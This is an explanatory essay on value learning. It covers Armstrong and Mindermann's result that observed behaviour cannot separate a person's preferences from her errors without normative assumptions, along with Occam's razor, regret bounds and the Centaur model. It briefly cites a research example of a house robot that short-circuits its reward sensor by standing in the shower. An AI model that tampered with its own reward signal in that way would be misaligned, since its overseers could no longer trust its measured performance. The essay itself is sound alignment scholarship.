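# Learning human preferences from behaviour: why unlabelled data is not enough, and when semi-supervised learning is needed

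## What does it mean to learn preferences from behaviour without labels?

Preference learning is the part of machine learning that uses data about people to work out what they want. Most of that data records what they did, such as the videos they watched, the roads they drove and the things they bought. People produce these records all day without trying, but they seldom state what they wanted. Economists, roboticists and AI safety researchers have therefore asked how much they can learn about a person's preferences from these records alone.

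Suppose a woman watches short videos on her phone past midnight most evenings, and the app's company keeps a complete log of her viewing. From the log, its engineers can predict fairly well that she will watch again tomorrow, and roughly which clips will keep her watching. They cannot tell whether she enjoys these hours or puts the phone down annoyed with herself, wishing she had gone to sleep, because the log would look the same in both cases. With another year of data, they could make better predictions but still could not tell which was true.

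### Policies, rewards and planners

The log is behaviour data: a record of what someone did in which situations, with no statement of what she wanted. It is a sample from her policy, the rule that gives her action in every situation, including those that have not come up yet, such as the phone charging in the kitchen. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that much of the work that models human error treats a person's policy as fixed over time. However, somebody who installed the app last week may still be finding out what she likes.

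A reward function represents a person's preferences as numbers, with higher numbers for what she wants more. Only the relative sizes matter, so doubling every number describes the same preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the link between her preferences and her behaviour a planner. A planner p is the process, including any errors and biases, that turns a reward function R into a policy p(R). If p(R) is the policy she actually follows, then the planner-reward pair (p, R) is one possible explanation of her behaviour. The planner may be perfectly rational, or it may be forgetful, impatient, or prone to overrate whatever comes next in the feed.

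At least two pairs of reward function and planner fit the late-night viewer. Her reward function may rank videos above sleep, with a planner that pursues them competently, or it may rank sleep above videos, with a planner that keeps her watching whenever a new clip starts automatically. Both pairs yield the same policy, so no amount of observing her could favour one over the other. More generally, Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function.

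Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer a reward function from observed behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a known reward and searches for behaviour that earns a lot of it. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey inverse reinforcement learning alongside an older, related field in econometrics. In their account, researchers in both fields infer preferences from choices over time by assuming that people are rational, meaning that their choices maximise expected reward given what they believe. Rawat and Rust contrast this with imitation learning, which learns the decision rule from pairs of situations and actions without assuming that the actions were good.

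*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, illustrates the contrast with an expert who provides example routes through a city. An imitator learns to drive as the expert does. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for the reward function that best explains the expert's routes, which can then be used to train a new driver. The textbook also notes that several reward functions may make the same behaviour optimal. This ambiguity arises even when the expert is flawless, and with the late-night viewer there is the further problem that nobody knows how flawed she is.

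### Labels, and what "unsupervised" means here

Learning methods differ in how much of their data is labelled. Suppose a computer has a hundred thousand photographs of animals. In supervised learning, every photograph is labelled with the animal's name, and the computer learns from these examples to name new ones. In unsupervised learning, none of the photographs are labelled. The computer can still group photographs that look alike, and one group may consist almost entirely of dogs, but nothing in the photographs links that group to the word "dog". In semi-supervised learning, only a few photographs, say fifty, are labelled. The computer forms groups from the unlabelled photographs and uses the fifty names to label the groups.

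This works only to the extent that the heaps match the names. If the task had been to sort the same photographs by the surname of the dog's owner, the heaps would have been of little use, and fifty names would have helped little in sorting the rest.

In the debate about preferences, "unsupervised" is used in a narrower sense than usual, to mean learning without preference labels. A preference label is data that somebody has told the learner to treat as evidence of what a person prefers, such as a comparison between two evenings or an answer in a survey. A system that learns to predict the viewer's next swipe without such labels is unsupervised in this sense. Technically it is still doing supervised learning, because her action serves as the label for the situation she was in, and Rawat and Rust class imitation as supervised learning.

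### The claim and where it comes from

The idea of teaching a machine values from labelled examples predates the argument that labels are necessary. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) observed that nobody can write by hand a formal test for whether a video contains a cat, so engineers train a recogniser on examples instead. He suggested approaching human values in the same indirect way, by training a learner on outcomes with ratings attached.

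In a paper accepted at NeurIPS 2018, Armstrong and Mindermann gave a reason to think that learning preferences from behaviour requires what they call a normative assumption. This is an assumption about what people want or how they err that observation alone cannot establish. Even a learner that knows a person's policy perfectly, and so has nothing left to learn from observation, cannot split that policy into a planner and a reward function. They also argue that a preference for simple explanations does not solve this problem.

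Armstrong later derived a short list of more general results from this paper. One is the claim examined here, that unsupervised learning cannot deduce human preferences and that at least semi-supervised learning is needed. Others, which have the same basis, are that observing humans is not enough to deduce the human theory of mind (the everyday skill of reading other people's wants and beliefs), and that programmers who fix a "bug" in a value-learning system are often putting in their own preferences.

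Armstrong illustrates the last of these in *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning*, with a company that wants less clickbait in its feed. Its programmers pick some examples, train a network to find similar posts, sort the candidates by hand, retrain and audit. They could find photographs of dogs in much the same way, but "dog" has a more or less objective definition. Clickbait is roughly whatever people click on without really wanting to see it, so every stage relies on the programmers' own sense of what other people want. Armstrong thinks the method could well succeed, because humans make very similar assumptions about one another and the programmers can rely on their own. He expects trouble where users and programmers differ, or where the material is unlike anything the programmers had in mind.

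Armstrong regards how much must be added from outside the behavioural data as the key question, and he leaves it open. People produce a great deal of data, which a system could exploit if it started from the right basic assumptions. But most of that data is by humans and for humans, who rarely spell out what they take for granted. The theorem doesn't determine how many assumptions are needed. Armstrong's hunch is that it's probably only a few, though maybe more than some optimists in the area believe.

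The claim that labels are needed does not strictly follow from the theorem, which establishes only that assumptions are needed. An engineer could write an assumption straight into the program and never collect a label. Rohin Shah describes one candidate in the comments on *What is ambitious value learning?*, his essay on learning a utility function good enough for a machine to act on. The assumption is that anything people do may be a mistake, except what they say about how they want their lives to go. A system with that rule could go through an existing archive of conversations and treat some of the sentences as labels, although nobody had labelled them. Shah adds that the rule could be wrong, and the person whose proposal he was describing replied that he himself was almost certainly mistaken about how he wanted his life to go. So "at least semi-supervised" is a fair summary only if a built-in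 rule of this kind counts as supervision. Armstrong does count it, and treats labelled data and assumptions as two ways of filling the same gap.

### Three claims that are easily confused

Everyone in this debate accepts that behaviour is evidence of preference, including those who argue that machines cannot learn preferences from behaviour alone. People who buy coffee every morning, for example, mostly like coffee. Armstrong and Mindermann call economists' practice of inferring preferences from choices "an often acceptable approximation", and they close by hoping that some minimal assumptions about planner and reward, together with enough data, will make it possible to infer the rest.

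They prove that behaviour does not determine a person's preferences without any assumptions about how the person chooses. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) contains a compact result of the same kind. Suppose the woman who enjoys her late evenings and another who regrets hers have indistinguishable logs. A procedure that sees only logs has to treat the two alike, so for at least one of them it picks the wrong action at least half the time, however long the logs run. According to the paper, this does not make it impossible to learn preferences, because the two women can still be told apart by direct and reliable statements of preference, by an intervention, or by a justified restriction on which kinds of people there are.

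Only evidence can show whether behaviour is too weak in practice, once we add the assumptions that people can realistically defend, and the answer may vary with the domain. In the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, Google Maps used 110 million trips to estimate a function for travellers' route preferences, with 360 million parameters, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. This is encouraging, but driving is a favourable case. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gives driving from one point to another as an example of a narrow task in which people behave roughly rationally and a crude model of their errors is enough. He doubts that the same approach would work for designing a city or running a company.

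*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) collects results on what happens when the learner assumes the wrong planner. In one result, for settings where actions vary continuously, arbitrarily small errors in the model of behaviour can produce almost arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. The result does not show how often this happens with ordinary data. The researchers propose training on behaviour paired with known rewards, which serve as labels.

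Google's engineers supplied an assumption about how drivers choose, so their success with routes is consistent with the theorem. The designers of a video app may also make an assumption about how users choose, and it may be right, so the theorem doesn't show that the app must get its users' preferences wrong.

### Imitating a person and helping her

None of this matters if a system only has to do what a person would do. Such a system needs only her policy, and a good enough record of her behaviour will supply a good approximation to it. The system will imitate her in the same way whether she is happy with what she watches or regrets it.

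Armstrong and Mindermann say a reward function is needed instead of a policy when a system must outperform humans, cope with new surroundings, or be interpretable to people. Coping with new surroundings is a problem partly because a record of past behaviour, unlike a complete policy, doesn't show what people would do in every situation. In an example from Rawat and Rust, Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, and the tax has varied so little that past behaviour alone could hardly show what a lower one would do. Economists estimated Danish car buyers' preferences and used them to compute what the buyers would choose under other tax rates. If the economists had known the buyers' complete policy, they could have looked up those choices.

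Christiano imagines having a table that lists what a human would do after any possible sequence of observations, and unlimited computing power to study it. He thinks finding any reasonable account of what that human wants would still be a wide-open problem. A more accurate model is normally better, but here perfect accuracy leads to "human mimicry and no farther". To do better than the person, a system needs a model of her mistakes so that it can identify which parts of her behaviour to discard. An app meant to help the late-night viewer has to choose, at some point after midnight, between starting another clip and suggesting that she go to bed, and predicting her next swipe more accurately does not determine which it should do.

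## Why does a complete record of behaviour leave preferences open?

Every real log has gaps, and a fuller one might show what the late-night viewer wants. Armstrong and Mindermann test this possibility by imagining a learner that has everything a log could ever contain.

### One equation with two unknowns

The argument starts from a world without rewards, which consists of the states a person can be in, the actions open to her, a starting state, and the probability of each next state after each action. A reward function R assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each pair of state and action. A planner p maps a reward function to a policy, and the pair (p, R) is compatible with the person's policy π if p(R) = π.

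The learner is given the whole policy π and the rules of this world. It must split π into a planner p and a reward function R, but it has only one equation, p(R) = π, for these two unknowns.

By Theorem 1 of their paper, for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner returns π when given R. To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π.

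Armstrong and Mindermann call this proof trivial. The second half of the theorem is that, for any planner that can produce π, some reward function fits. Complete knowledge of behaviour therefore rules out no reward functions, and it rules out only planners that could never produce this behaviour.

We find a planner that ignores what a person wants implausible as a model of a human being because of what we already believe about how people choose. The equation does not include those beliefs.

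A statistician might reply that the learner should look for the most probable explanation and not worry about every possible one. For that it needs the likelihood, which is the probability that she would behave as she does if R were what she wanted:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) · P(p), summed over all planners p.

Each planner returns one policy for a given R, so P(π | R, p) is 1 if p(R) = π and 0 otherwise. The likelihood is therefore the total prior probability of the planners that turn R into π. If the viewer can want only videos or sleep, and can only watch or go to bed, there are four possible planners.

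| Planner | If she wants videos | If she wants sleep |
|---|---|---|
| Competent | watches | goes to bed |
| Contrary | goes to bed | watches |
| Stuck to the phone | watches | watches |
| Always in bed | goes to bed | goes to bed |

She watches videos. If all four planners are equally probable, the likelihood of this is one half whether she wants videos or sleep, so her behaviour is no evidence either way. Suppose instead that the competent planner has a probability of 70 per cent, the stuck planner 20 and the other two 5 each. The likelihood is then 0.9 if she wants videos and 0.25 if she wants sleep, so her watching is good evidence that she wants videos. If the figures for the competent and contrary planners are swapped, the same behaviour is equally good evidence that she wants sleep. The likelihood cannot be calculated without choosing the planners' probabilities, P(p), so Armstrong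 and Mindermann call it undefined. They regard this as an instance of David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption.

### Three pairs that fit every policy

Armstrong and Mindermann also construct three degenerate pairs, using nothing but the policy itself.

One explanation combines a reward function that is zero everywhere with an indifferent planner, p_π, which returns π for every reward function, so p_π(0) = π. In this explanation, the viewer watches despite having no preferences.

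Another account combines a greedy planner with a reward for doing whatever she does. The greedy planner p_g picks the action with the highest immediate reward in each state. The reward function R_π assigns 1 to the action that π prescribes in that state and 0 to any other. The planner therefore always picks the action that π prescribes, so p_g(R_π) = π. On this account, she wants everything she does, including watching the clip at half past midnight and sleeping through her alarm the next morning.

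The remaining pair negates both the planner and the reward function of the greedy pair. The negative of a planner treats a reward function as the original planner would treat that function's negative, so −p(R) = p(−R). The planner −p_g therefore always picks the action with the lowest immediate reward. The reward function −R_π gives −1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else. Together they produce her policy, since −p_g(−R_π) = p_g(R_π) = π, but they imply that she dislikes everything she does.

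An assistant trying to help her would act very differently depending on which pair it believed. With the zero reward, nothing it did could matter to her. With R_π it would help her do what she was going to do anyway, and with −R_π it would try to stop her. Every compatible pair, including the sensible ones, has a double negative that predicts the same behaviour. If one pair describes her as preferring sleep but giving in to the next clip, its double negative describes her as preferring to lose sleep, and both predict the same evenings. These pairs can be simple even though they look contrived, so a learner that favours simple explanations will not necessarily reject them.

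### An agent with three buttons

The degenerate pairs are implausible and so easy to dismiss, but Armstrong gives an example with several natural readings in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, an essay that preceded the paper. An agent H can press button B(0) or button B(1), and an outsider can press button X. The example specifies H's entire algorithm. H presses B(0) every turn until somebody presses X, then switches to B(1), and switches back if somebody presses X again. After a large number of turns, it shuts off.

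Armstrong offers three candidate reward functions. R(0) counts presses of B(0). Under R(0), pressing X overrides what H wants, as coercive brain surgery might. R(1) counts presses of B(1). Under R(1), pressing X frees H from something like an annoying social obligation. R(2) counts presses of B(0) while X has been pressed an even number of times, and presses of B(1) otherwise. Under R(2), pressing X changes which button H enjoys, and H is always perfectly rational.

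Suppose H runs for ten turns and somebody presses X after the fourth. H scores 4 out of 10 under R(0), 6 under R(1) and 10 under R(2). H behaves the same way whichever of these is right, but someone who wanted to help H would guard X from outsiders if it were R(0), press X at once if it were R(1), and ignore X if it were R(2).

Readers of *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* doubted that H has anything to do with people. One noted that a retractable pen also behaves differently after someone presses its button, and asked why we shouldn't conclude that H has no preferences. Armstrong replied that many human values that people haven't examined closely are like H, swayed by things that may or may not be relevant to value. The objection still has some force, because people predict and compare outcomes and H does not. But Armstrong offered H as an illustration, and the theorem does not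 depend on it.

Evolutionary fitness doesn't settle what H prefers, because H's goals may differ from evolution's. Another reader argued that if pressing X lowers H's fitness, then X damages H, and R(0) is the better reading. Armstrong and Mindermann reject a similar idea for humans because human goals are certainly not evolution's.

### The viewer in numbers

People are less regular than H, and the viewer does not watch every evening. Many researchers allow for this by assuming noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality. A person then chooses each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value, so she usually picks the better option but sometimes slips. With two options, the formula reduces to

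P(watch) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b·d)).

Here d is how much better watching is for her than sleeping, and b is how reliably she follows her preference. If b = 0, she chooses each option with equal probability, and if b is high, she nearly always chooses the one she prefers. If b is negative, she tends to choose the one she likes less.

Suppose she watches on 73 per cent of evenings. Solving the formula gives b·d = ln(0.73/0.27), which is about 1. The record determines only this product, so each of the following explanations fits it equally well. She may prefer watching by one unit and follow that preference loosely (b = 1, d = 1). She may prefer it by only a tenth of a unit and follow that preference closely (b = 10, d = 0.1). Or she may prefer sleep by one unit and tend to do the opposite of what she prefers (b = −1, d = −1).

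Observing more evenings gives the learner a more precise estimate of the product b·d, but doesn't help it separate b from d. After a hundred evenings the learner would know that b·d is 1, give or take about 0.45, and after a thousand, give or take about 0.14.

The two accounts in which she prefers watching rank her options in the same order, so the difference between them often doesn't matter. The size of d matters only when someone has to compare it with something measured separately, such as another person's loss. The sign of d matters even without such a comparison, because a reminder to go to bed would help her if d is −1 and annoy her if d is 1. Researchers normally exclude the negative case by requiring b to be positive, which assumes that people are more likely to choose what they prefer. This is probably true of most choices, but it is in doubt for her choices after midnight. A trustworthy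 answer from her about whether she would rather have slept would settle the sign, but the log doesn't contain one.

If the assumption is wrong, more data makes the inference worse. Armstrong and Mindermann note that repeated mistakes mislead a learner that assumes noisy rationality. Each additional evening of watching that the viewer regrets would make such a learner more confident that she enjoys it.

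### How much can go wrong

Theorem 1 leaves open whether the ambiguity does any harm, because a cautious system might still be able to act in a way that is tolerable whatever the person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann rule this out using a result from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studies machines whose reward signal may be wrong.

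Regret is the difference between the reward a system earns and the most it could have earned under the true reward function. A policy's worst-case regret is its highest regret across all possible reward functions. However designers choose the policy, its worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible policy.

Everitt and colleagues prove this by pairing each reward function with its mirror image, in which every reward r becomes 1 − r. Suppose an app decides on each of ten nights whether to start another clip or suggest bed, and the viewer always goes along with it. She gains one point for each night spent as she prefers. If the app starts a clip on k nights, she gains k points if she prefers videos and 10 − k if she prefers sleep. She could have had ten in either case, so the regret is 10 − k or k, respectively. These add up to ten, so the larger is at least five, which is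 half the regret of getting every night wrong. Splitting the nights evenly gives a regret of exactly five in either case, and no plan can guarantee less.

Everitt and colleagues give the example of a house robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. Although the shower reward looks fake to us, the reward for baking cakes might be the fake one if any kind of corruption is possible, so the robot cannot determine which to pursue. Armstrong and Mindermann apply this idea to human behaviour by treating a person's policy as a corrupted version of the policy that would be best for her.

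The bound is a worst case over all conceivable reward functions, including many that no human has ever had, so it does not predict that a real app will do half as badly as possible. Everitt and colleagues find their theorem unsurprising, since allowing every kind of corruption removes any connection between the observed and the true reward. They take it as a reason to state precisely how the two are related. But they also show that, even under quite strong simplifying assumptions, learners that account for possible corruption can still have nearly the maximum regret.

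### Why more environments do not help

Researchers had long known of other reasons why behaviour fits many reward functions. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) separates two kinds of ambiguity that arise even if the person always acts optimally.

Amin and Singh call one source of this ambiguity representational. Adding the same amount to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, doesn't change a person's choices, so the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) lead to the same behaviour everywhere. They therefore treat such reward functions as equivalent and use the version whose lowest value is 0 and highest is 1. They also set aside the constant reward function, which no observation can exclude because it makes all behaviour equally good.

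The other kind is experimental and comes from watching someone in too few environments. Suppose a driver always takes the coast road, which is both quicker and prettier than the inland road. Nobody can tell from this whether she cares about speed or scenery. If roadworks then make the coast road the slower one, an optimal driver's next trip will show which matters more to her. Each observed policy puts a set of linear constraints on the reward function, and each new environment adds more. Amin and Singh show that a learner free to choose how actions lead to outcomes can recover the reward function, up to rescaling, from a small number of environments that grows with the logarithm of the size of the problem.

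This works only because the learner knows that the driver chooses what is best for her. If she might be making mistakes, then staying on the coast road during the roadworks could mean that she loves the view, or that she wants to be quick but drives out of habit. A new environment gives the learner a new observation, but the learner must also work out how she errs there. Theorem 1 already covers adding environments, because π can include her behaviour in every environment that anyone could build. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore add a further kind of ambiguity, which arises from irrationality and may remain even with more environments.

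### Couldn't we just watch her in other situations?

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who calls with a strong hand against a confident opponent, Bob. She may want his money and expect to win. Or she may be in love with him, believe he has the better hand, and want to flatter him by losing. The two reward functions are exact opposites for this one decision, but both lead to the same call. In everyday life we find out what people want by watching them in other situations.

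Several people pointed out to Armstrong that we could resolve the uncertainty by observing how Alice responds when Bob flirts with her, what she tells her closest friends, and how she plays after a glimpse of his cards. In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong agrees that this would settle it for us, but argues that we would be relying on many assumptions about people, such as that someone in love usually welcomes flirtation and that people are fairly honest with close friends. Without such assumptions, an agent who loves Bob could act in every situation just as a money-loving Alice would. We would not consider such an agent human, but that judgement comes from our idea of what humans are like.

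The same is true of the viewer. Suppose she leaves her phone to charge in the kitchen at ten in the evening. Most of us would conclude that she wants to sleep and doesn't trust herself at midnight. This sensible reading assumes that she chooses better at ten than at midnight. But at ten she might be following health advice that does nothing for her, and at midnight she might be enjoying herself. In the formula above, b would be positive at one hour and negative at the other, but her behaviour doesn't show at which hour it is positive.

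One reader put the objection more bluntly in the comments on Armstrong's earlier essay. That morning he had used a kitchen knife to make a sandwich instead of stabbing himself, and he thought this alone was enough to reject the reward functions that reverse what he wants. Armstrong agreed that particular reward functions are easy to rule out, but said that very many others would remain, many of them simpler than the sensible one. The reader expected a few such obvious constraints to remove most of the harmful candidates. Armstrong strongly disagreed and asked him to write the constraints out.

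The reader is right that the need for assumptions is not, on its own, a strong argument against inverse reinforcement learning, since plausible assumptions are easy to find. But the sandwich rules out the reversed reward function only if he meant to make it, which is itself an assumption about his planner. An observer without our background could badly misjudge what people want. A commenter on *How an alien theory of mind might be unlearnable* imagines aliens inferring that humans don't want to be rich, because humans leave so many opportunities for profit unused. Another commenter suggests pointing out such an opportunity to someone. If they then take it, they probably just hadn't noticed it before. This commenter concedes that working out what people have and haven't noticed may be intractable.

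One solution is to look at more than behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann write two short programs for Alice that make the same call. The first estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half, while the second estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is below one half. A reader of the code would say that the first Alice wants money and the second wants Bob. This relies on the variable called "chance of winning" really representing that chance. For a human, someone would have to find what represents it in her brain.

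### Centaur, a general predictor of human choices

No real system has a person's complete policy. Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, is perhaps the closest to a general predictor of human choices. They built it from Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta. They wrote out 160 psychological experiments as text, with 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people, and trained the model to predict each choice from the text before it. They adjusted only added parameters, equal in number to 0.15 per cent of the original model's.

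They trained Centaur on 90 per cent of the participants and tested it on the rest. They scored each model by its negative log-likelihood, which is lower when the model gives higher probabilities to the choices people made. Centaur averaged 0.44, the original Llama 0.58, and specialised models from cognitive science 0.56. These scores mean that Centaur typically gave the actual choice a probability of about 64 per cent, compared with 56 for Llama and 57 for the specialised models. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. It also predicted people's choices better than Llama did in a gambling task with an unfamiliar number of options and in logical reasoning, which the researchers had kept out of its training.

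This is still far from complete knowledge of anyone's policy. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that Bowers and his colleagues found Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times considerably different from a human's. Better training might fix that, but Centaur learned only to predict people's responses, which is different from knowing what they want.

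A later test suggests that a model may need little information about what people are trying to do in order to predict their choices well. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025) used the four tasks on which Centaur fits people best, and either deleted the task instructions or replaced them with an order always to answer J. In both conditions, Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks. Its predictions were worse than with the proper instructions, so it did make some use of them. But much of its success seems to come from patterns in the responses themselves, such as whether a person tends to repeat an answer or switch.

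*Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) argues that Centaur is on a path towards a model of behaviour without cognition. Existing theories of the mind rule out certain patterns, such as memories that become easier to recall as time passes, but Centaur's method could fit these and almost any other data with statistical regularities. Theorem 1 relies on a similar freedom, because if any planner is allowed, any reward function can explain any behaviour.

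Binz and colleagues do show that Centaur can help researchers find simpler explanations. In one experiment, people chose between two products, each with positive or negative ratings from four experts. The original models of this task used the same exponential rule as the viewer's formula. Their designers set each expert's weight by hand and estimated only the reliability, b, from the data. Binz and colleagues looked for choices that Centaur predicted and a simple model missed, and found that people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert approved of it. Combining two rules of thumb gave a readable model that fitted the choices about as well as Centaur. This model describes how people weigh the experts, but a person who gives one expert a lot of weight may value that expert's judgement or may just want to avoid comparing all four.

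## Does choosing the simplest explanation settle the question?

When several explanations fit the same facts, scientists usually choose the simplest, a principle called Occam's razor. For example, the two rules of thumb account for people's product choices about as well as Centaur does, but they are a more useful theory, largely because they are so much shorter. A learner could apply the same principle to the late-night viewer by choosing the simplest planner-reward pair that reproduces her behaviour.

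Choosing the simplest explanation is a natural reply, because favouring simplicity gets ordinary learning around similar impossibility results. Someone who sees the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 8 can't prove that 10 comes next, since infinitely many rules continue the series differently. If all those rules were equally probable, the numbers so far would be no evidence about the next one. A learner that starts by giving simple rules a higher probability will expect 10, and will usually be right. Results of this kind are called no-free-lunch theorems, and Armstrong and Mindermann note that researchers generally get around them by favouring simplicity. They find it surprising that this fails for preferences.

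Even in ordinary prediction, favouring simplicity is an assumption. Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, examines a mathematical theory of prediction that favours hypotheses with short programs. Sterkenburg concludes that the theory doesn't justify Occam's razor, although people sometimes suggest it does, and that what looks like simplicity in the theory is a specific assumption about the data, roughly that a computable process produces it. The theory's predictions depend heavily on this assumption.

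### Measuring simplicity

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object. A million alternating zeros and ones have low complexity, since one line of code can print them. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the list would print them. A learner that follows Occam's razor in this form gives an explanation of complexity K a prior probability proportional to 2^(−K). Each extra bit halves the probability, so twenty extra bits divide it by about a million.

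The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. For any two languages, the lengths differ by at most a constant, the length of the code needed to describe one language in the other, but this constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a language in which the single character 0 stands for the sensible explanation of a person's behaviour, while every other explanation needs an extremely long program. Occam's razor would select the sensible explanation in that language, but only because the language's designer already knew which explanation that was.

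Their results therefore apply only to "reasonable" languages, and what makes a language reasonable is a long-standing open problem. For their purposes, they require a few basic operations to be short, such as applying a planner to a reward function, picking the action with the highest reward, and reversing a sign. This requirement is mild, since picking the highest item takes a loop and a comparison in most programming languages.

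### Why the degenerate pairs are among the simplest

Any planner-reward pair that fits a policy π contains that policy, because anyone who has p and R can obtain π by applying one to the other. One short instruction therefore turns a program for the pair into a program for the policy:

K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + a few bits.

So no explanation can be much simpler than the behaviour it explains. Conversely, anyone with a program for π can turn it into a degenerate pair at almost no cost. The indifferent pair adds little more than a zero reward, and the greedy pair little more than a reward for following π. Hence

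K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(π) + a few bits.

Suppose the shortest program for the viewer's whole policy is a million bits long, and each of these conversions adds at most 100 bits. Then every explanation of her behaviour is at least 999,900 bits long, and the explanation that she wants nothing and simply acts as she does is at most 1,000,100 bits long.

Armstrong and Mindermann state the general result as Proposition 7. If each conversion adds at most c bits, each of the three degenerate pairs is within c bits of the simplest pair that fits the policy. They prove this in a few lines, but the result is weaker when c is larger. If c were 100, a degenerate pair could count as one of the simplest and still be 2^100 times less probable than the simplest pair.

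In the published NeurIPS reviews of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper, one reviewer similarly criticised the submitted version because the constant c could be large, the number of pairs counted among "the simplest" grew exponentially with c, and the paper gave no upper bound. The later version still gives none, and requires a c "that we feel is intuitively low enough".

### A person's wants and their exact opposite

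Reversing the signs of both planner and reward turns an explanation into its double negative and takes only a few symbols. Undoing the reversal takes no more, so the two explanations differ in complexity by at most c bits. This is Proposition 8, and its proof is also complete for any reasonable language.

Occam's razor does not reliably favour the right explanation over its double negative, because the double negative can be written without extra minus signs and so need not be longer. Suppose one explanation is that the viewer values hours asleep and aims for the highest total, except that she gives in when a new clip starts. Its double negative is that she values hours awake and aims for the lowest total, with the same exception. "Asleep" and "awake" are about equally easy to define, and so are "highest" and "lowest". Which explanation is a few bits shorter depends on the programming language,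 not on the viewer.

A designer can rule out the second explanation by stipulating that people aim for what they value, but this is a normative assumption that does not follow from a preference for simple explanations.

### Is the sensible explanation more complex?

Neither proposition rules out that the sensible explanation is the simplest. The viewer's brain may combine fairly stable wants with a fairly regular set of weaknesses, and the shortest program for her policy might compute it the same way. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly more complex, since each would consist of that same computation with something added.

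Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that choosing the simplest explanation settles the question. They conjecture (Conjecture 9) that the complexity of a sensible pair, one that agrees with human judgements about rationality, is not close to the minimum. They argue for this mostly qualitatively because, they say, anyone who could define "sensible" formally would probably have solved the problem already.

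Part of the case is how detailed human error is. One example is an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to influence a judgement, in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A sensible explanation must specify how strong this bias is, for which people, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. In effect, the sensible pair contains a map of errors that gives, for every situation, how much the person loses by acting as she does. The degenerate pairs have trivial maps. With the indifferent and greedy pairs she never loses anything, and with the negated greedy pair she loses the same amount at every step.

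A detailed map makes the sensible pair complex, but her policy is complex too. The map's detail therefore matters only if it includes information that a short rule couldn't extract from the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann recognise this, and they offer disagreement between people as evidence that the map does include such information. Americans and Indians have given systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. The Allais paradox is a pair of choices between gambles in which many people depart from standard decision theory. In a study of it, participants disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The order of the questions can also change what people report about their own values. A sensible pair therefore also contains information about whoever judged it sensible.

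This shows that the policy is missing some information, but it doesn't show that it is missing a lot. Picking one out of a thousand rival judgements takes only ten bits. Disagreements would add thousands of bits only if there were many of them and they were largely independent of one another.

Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that people have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple rule that separates wants from errors. They call this indicative but not proof. It is fairly weak evidence, because short programs can be extremely hard to find even when they exist.

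In the version that the NeurIPS reviewers read, a theorem assumed that the map of errors stays complex even when the policy is known. One reviewer called this a strong assumption that the paper didn't justify, but found the reply convincing and raised the score. Another complained that the paper made strong claims about human behaviour without testing any humans on a task. That reviewer added that existing methods don't guarantee finding the true reward, but still perform closely enough and come with some guarantees.

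The conjecture is plausible but unproven. If it is false, Occam's razor may eliminate the degenerate pairs. The sensible pair and its double negative would still be within c bits of each other, because Proposition 8 does not depend on the conjecture.

### Why more data never changes the odds

In ordinary prediction, the choice of programming language hardly matters in the long run. Changing the language changes each hypothesis's starting probability, but Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) point out in *Agents and Devices* that the effect of this initial bias quickly vanishes as evidence comes in. Hypotheses that predict badly lose probability, however probable they were at the start.

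Two explanations that predict the same behaviour can't separate in this way. By Bayes' rule, evidence changes their relative probability according to

new odds = old odds × (probability of the data under A ÷ probability of the data under B),

and when A and B make identical predictions, the fraction is always 1. If a learner starts out thinking it a thousand times more probable that the viewer wants videos than that she wants sleep, and both explanations fit exactly, it will think the same after fifty years of evenings. Whatever the prior contained, including an accident of the programming language, stays there for good.

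Armstrong illustrates this in *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* with a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment could favour general relativity over this theory, so the only reason to reject the angels is that they are a needless complication. The choice makes little practical difference in physics, because both theories make the same predictions. It matters far more with preferences, because a machine would act on whichever preferences it inferred.

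A commenter on Armstrong's essay gives the example of someone who drinks coffee every morning. A machine might infer that she would rather not, but can't wake up without it, and help her drink less. It might also infer that people want heroin and avoid it by mistake, because someone who had tried it would behave as if they wanted it. By Theorem 1, both inferences can fit everything people do.

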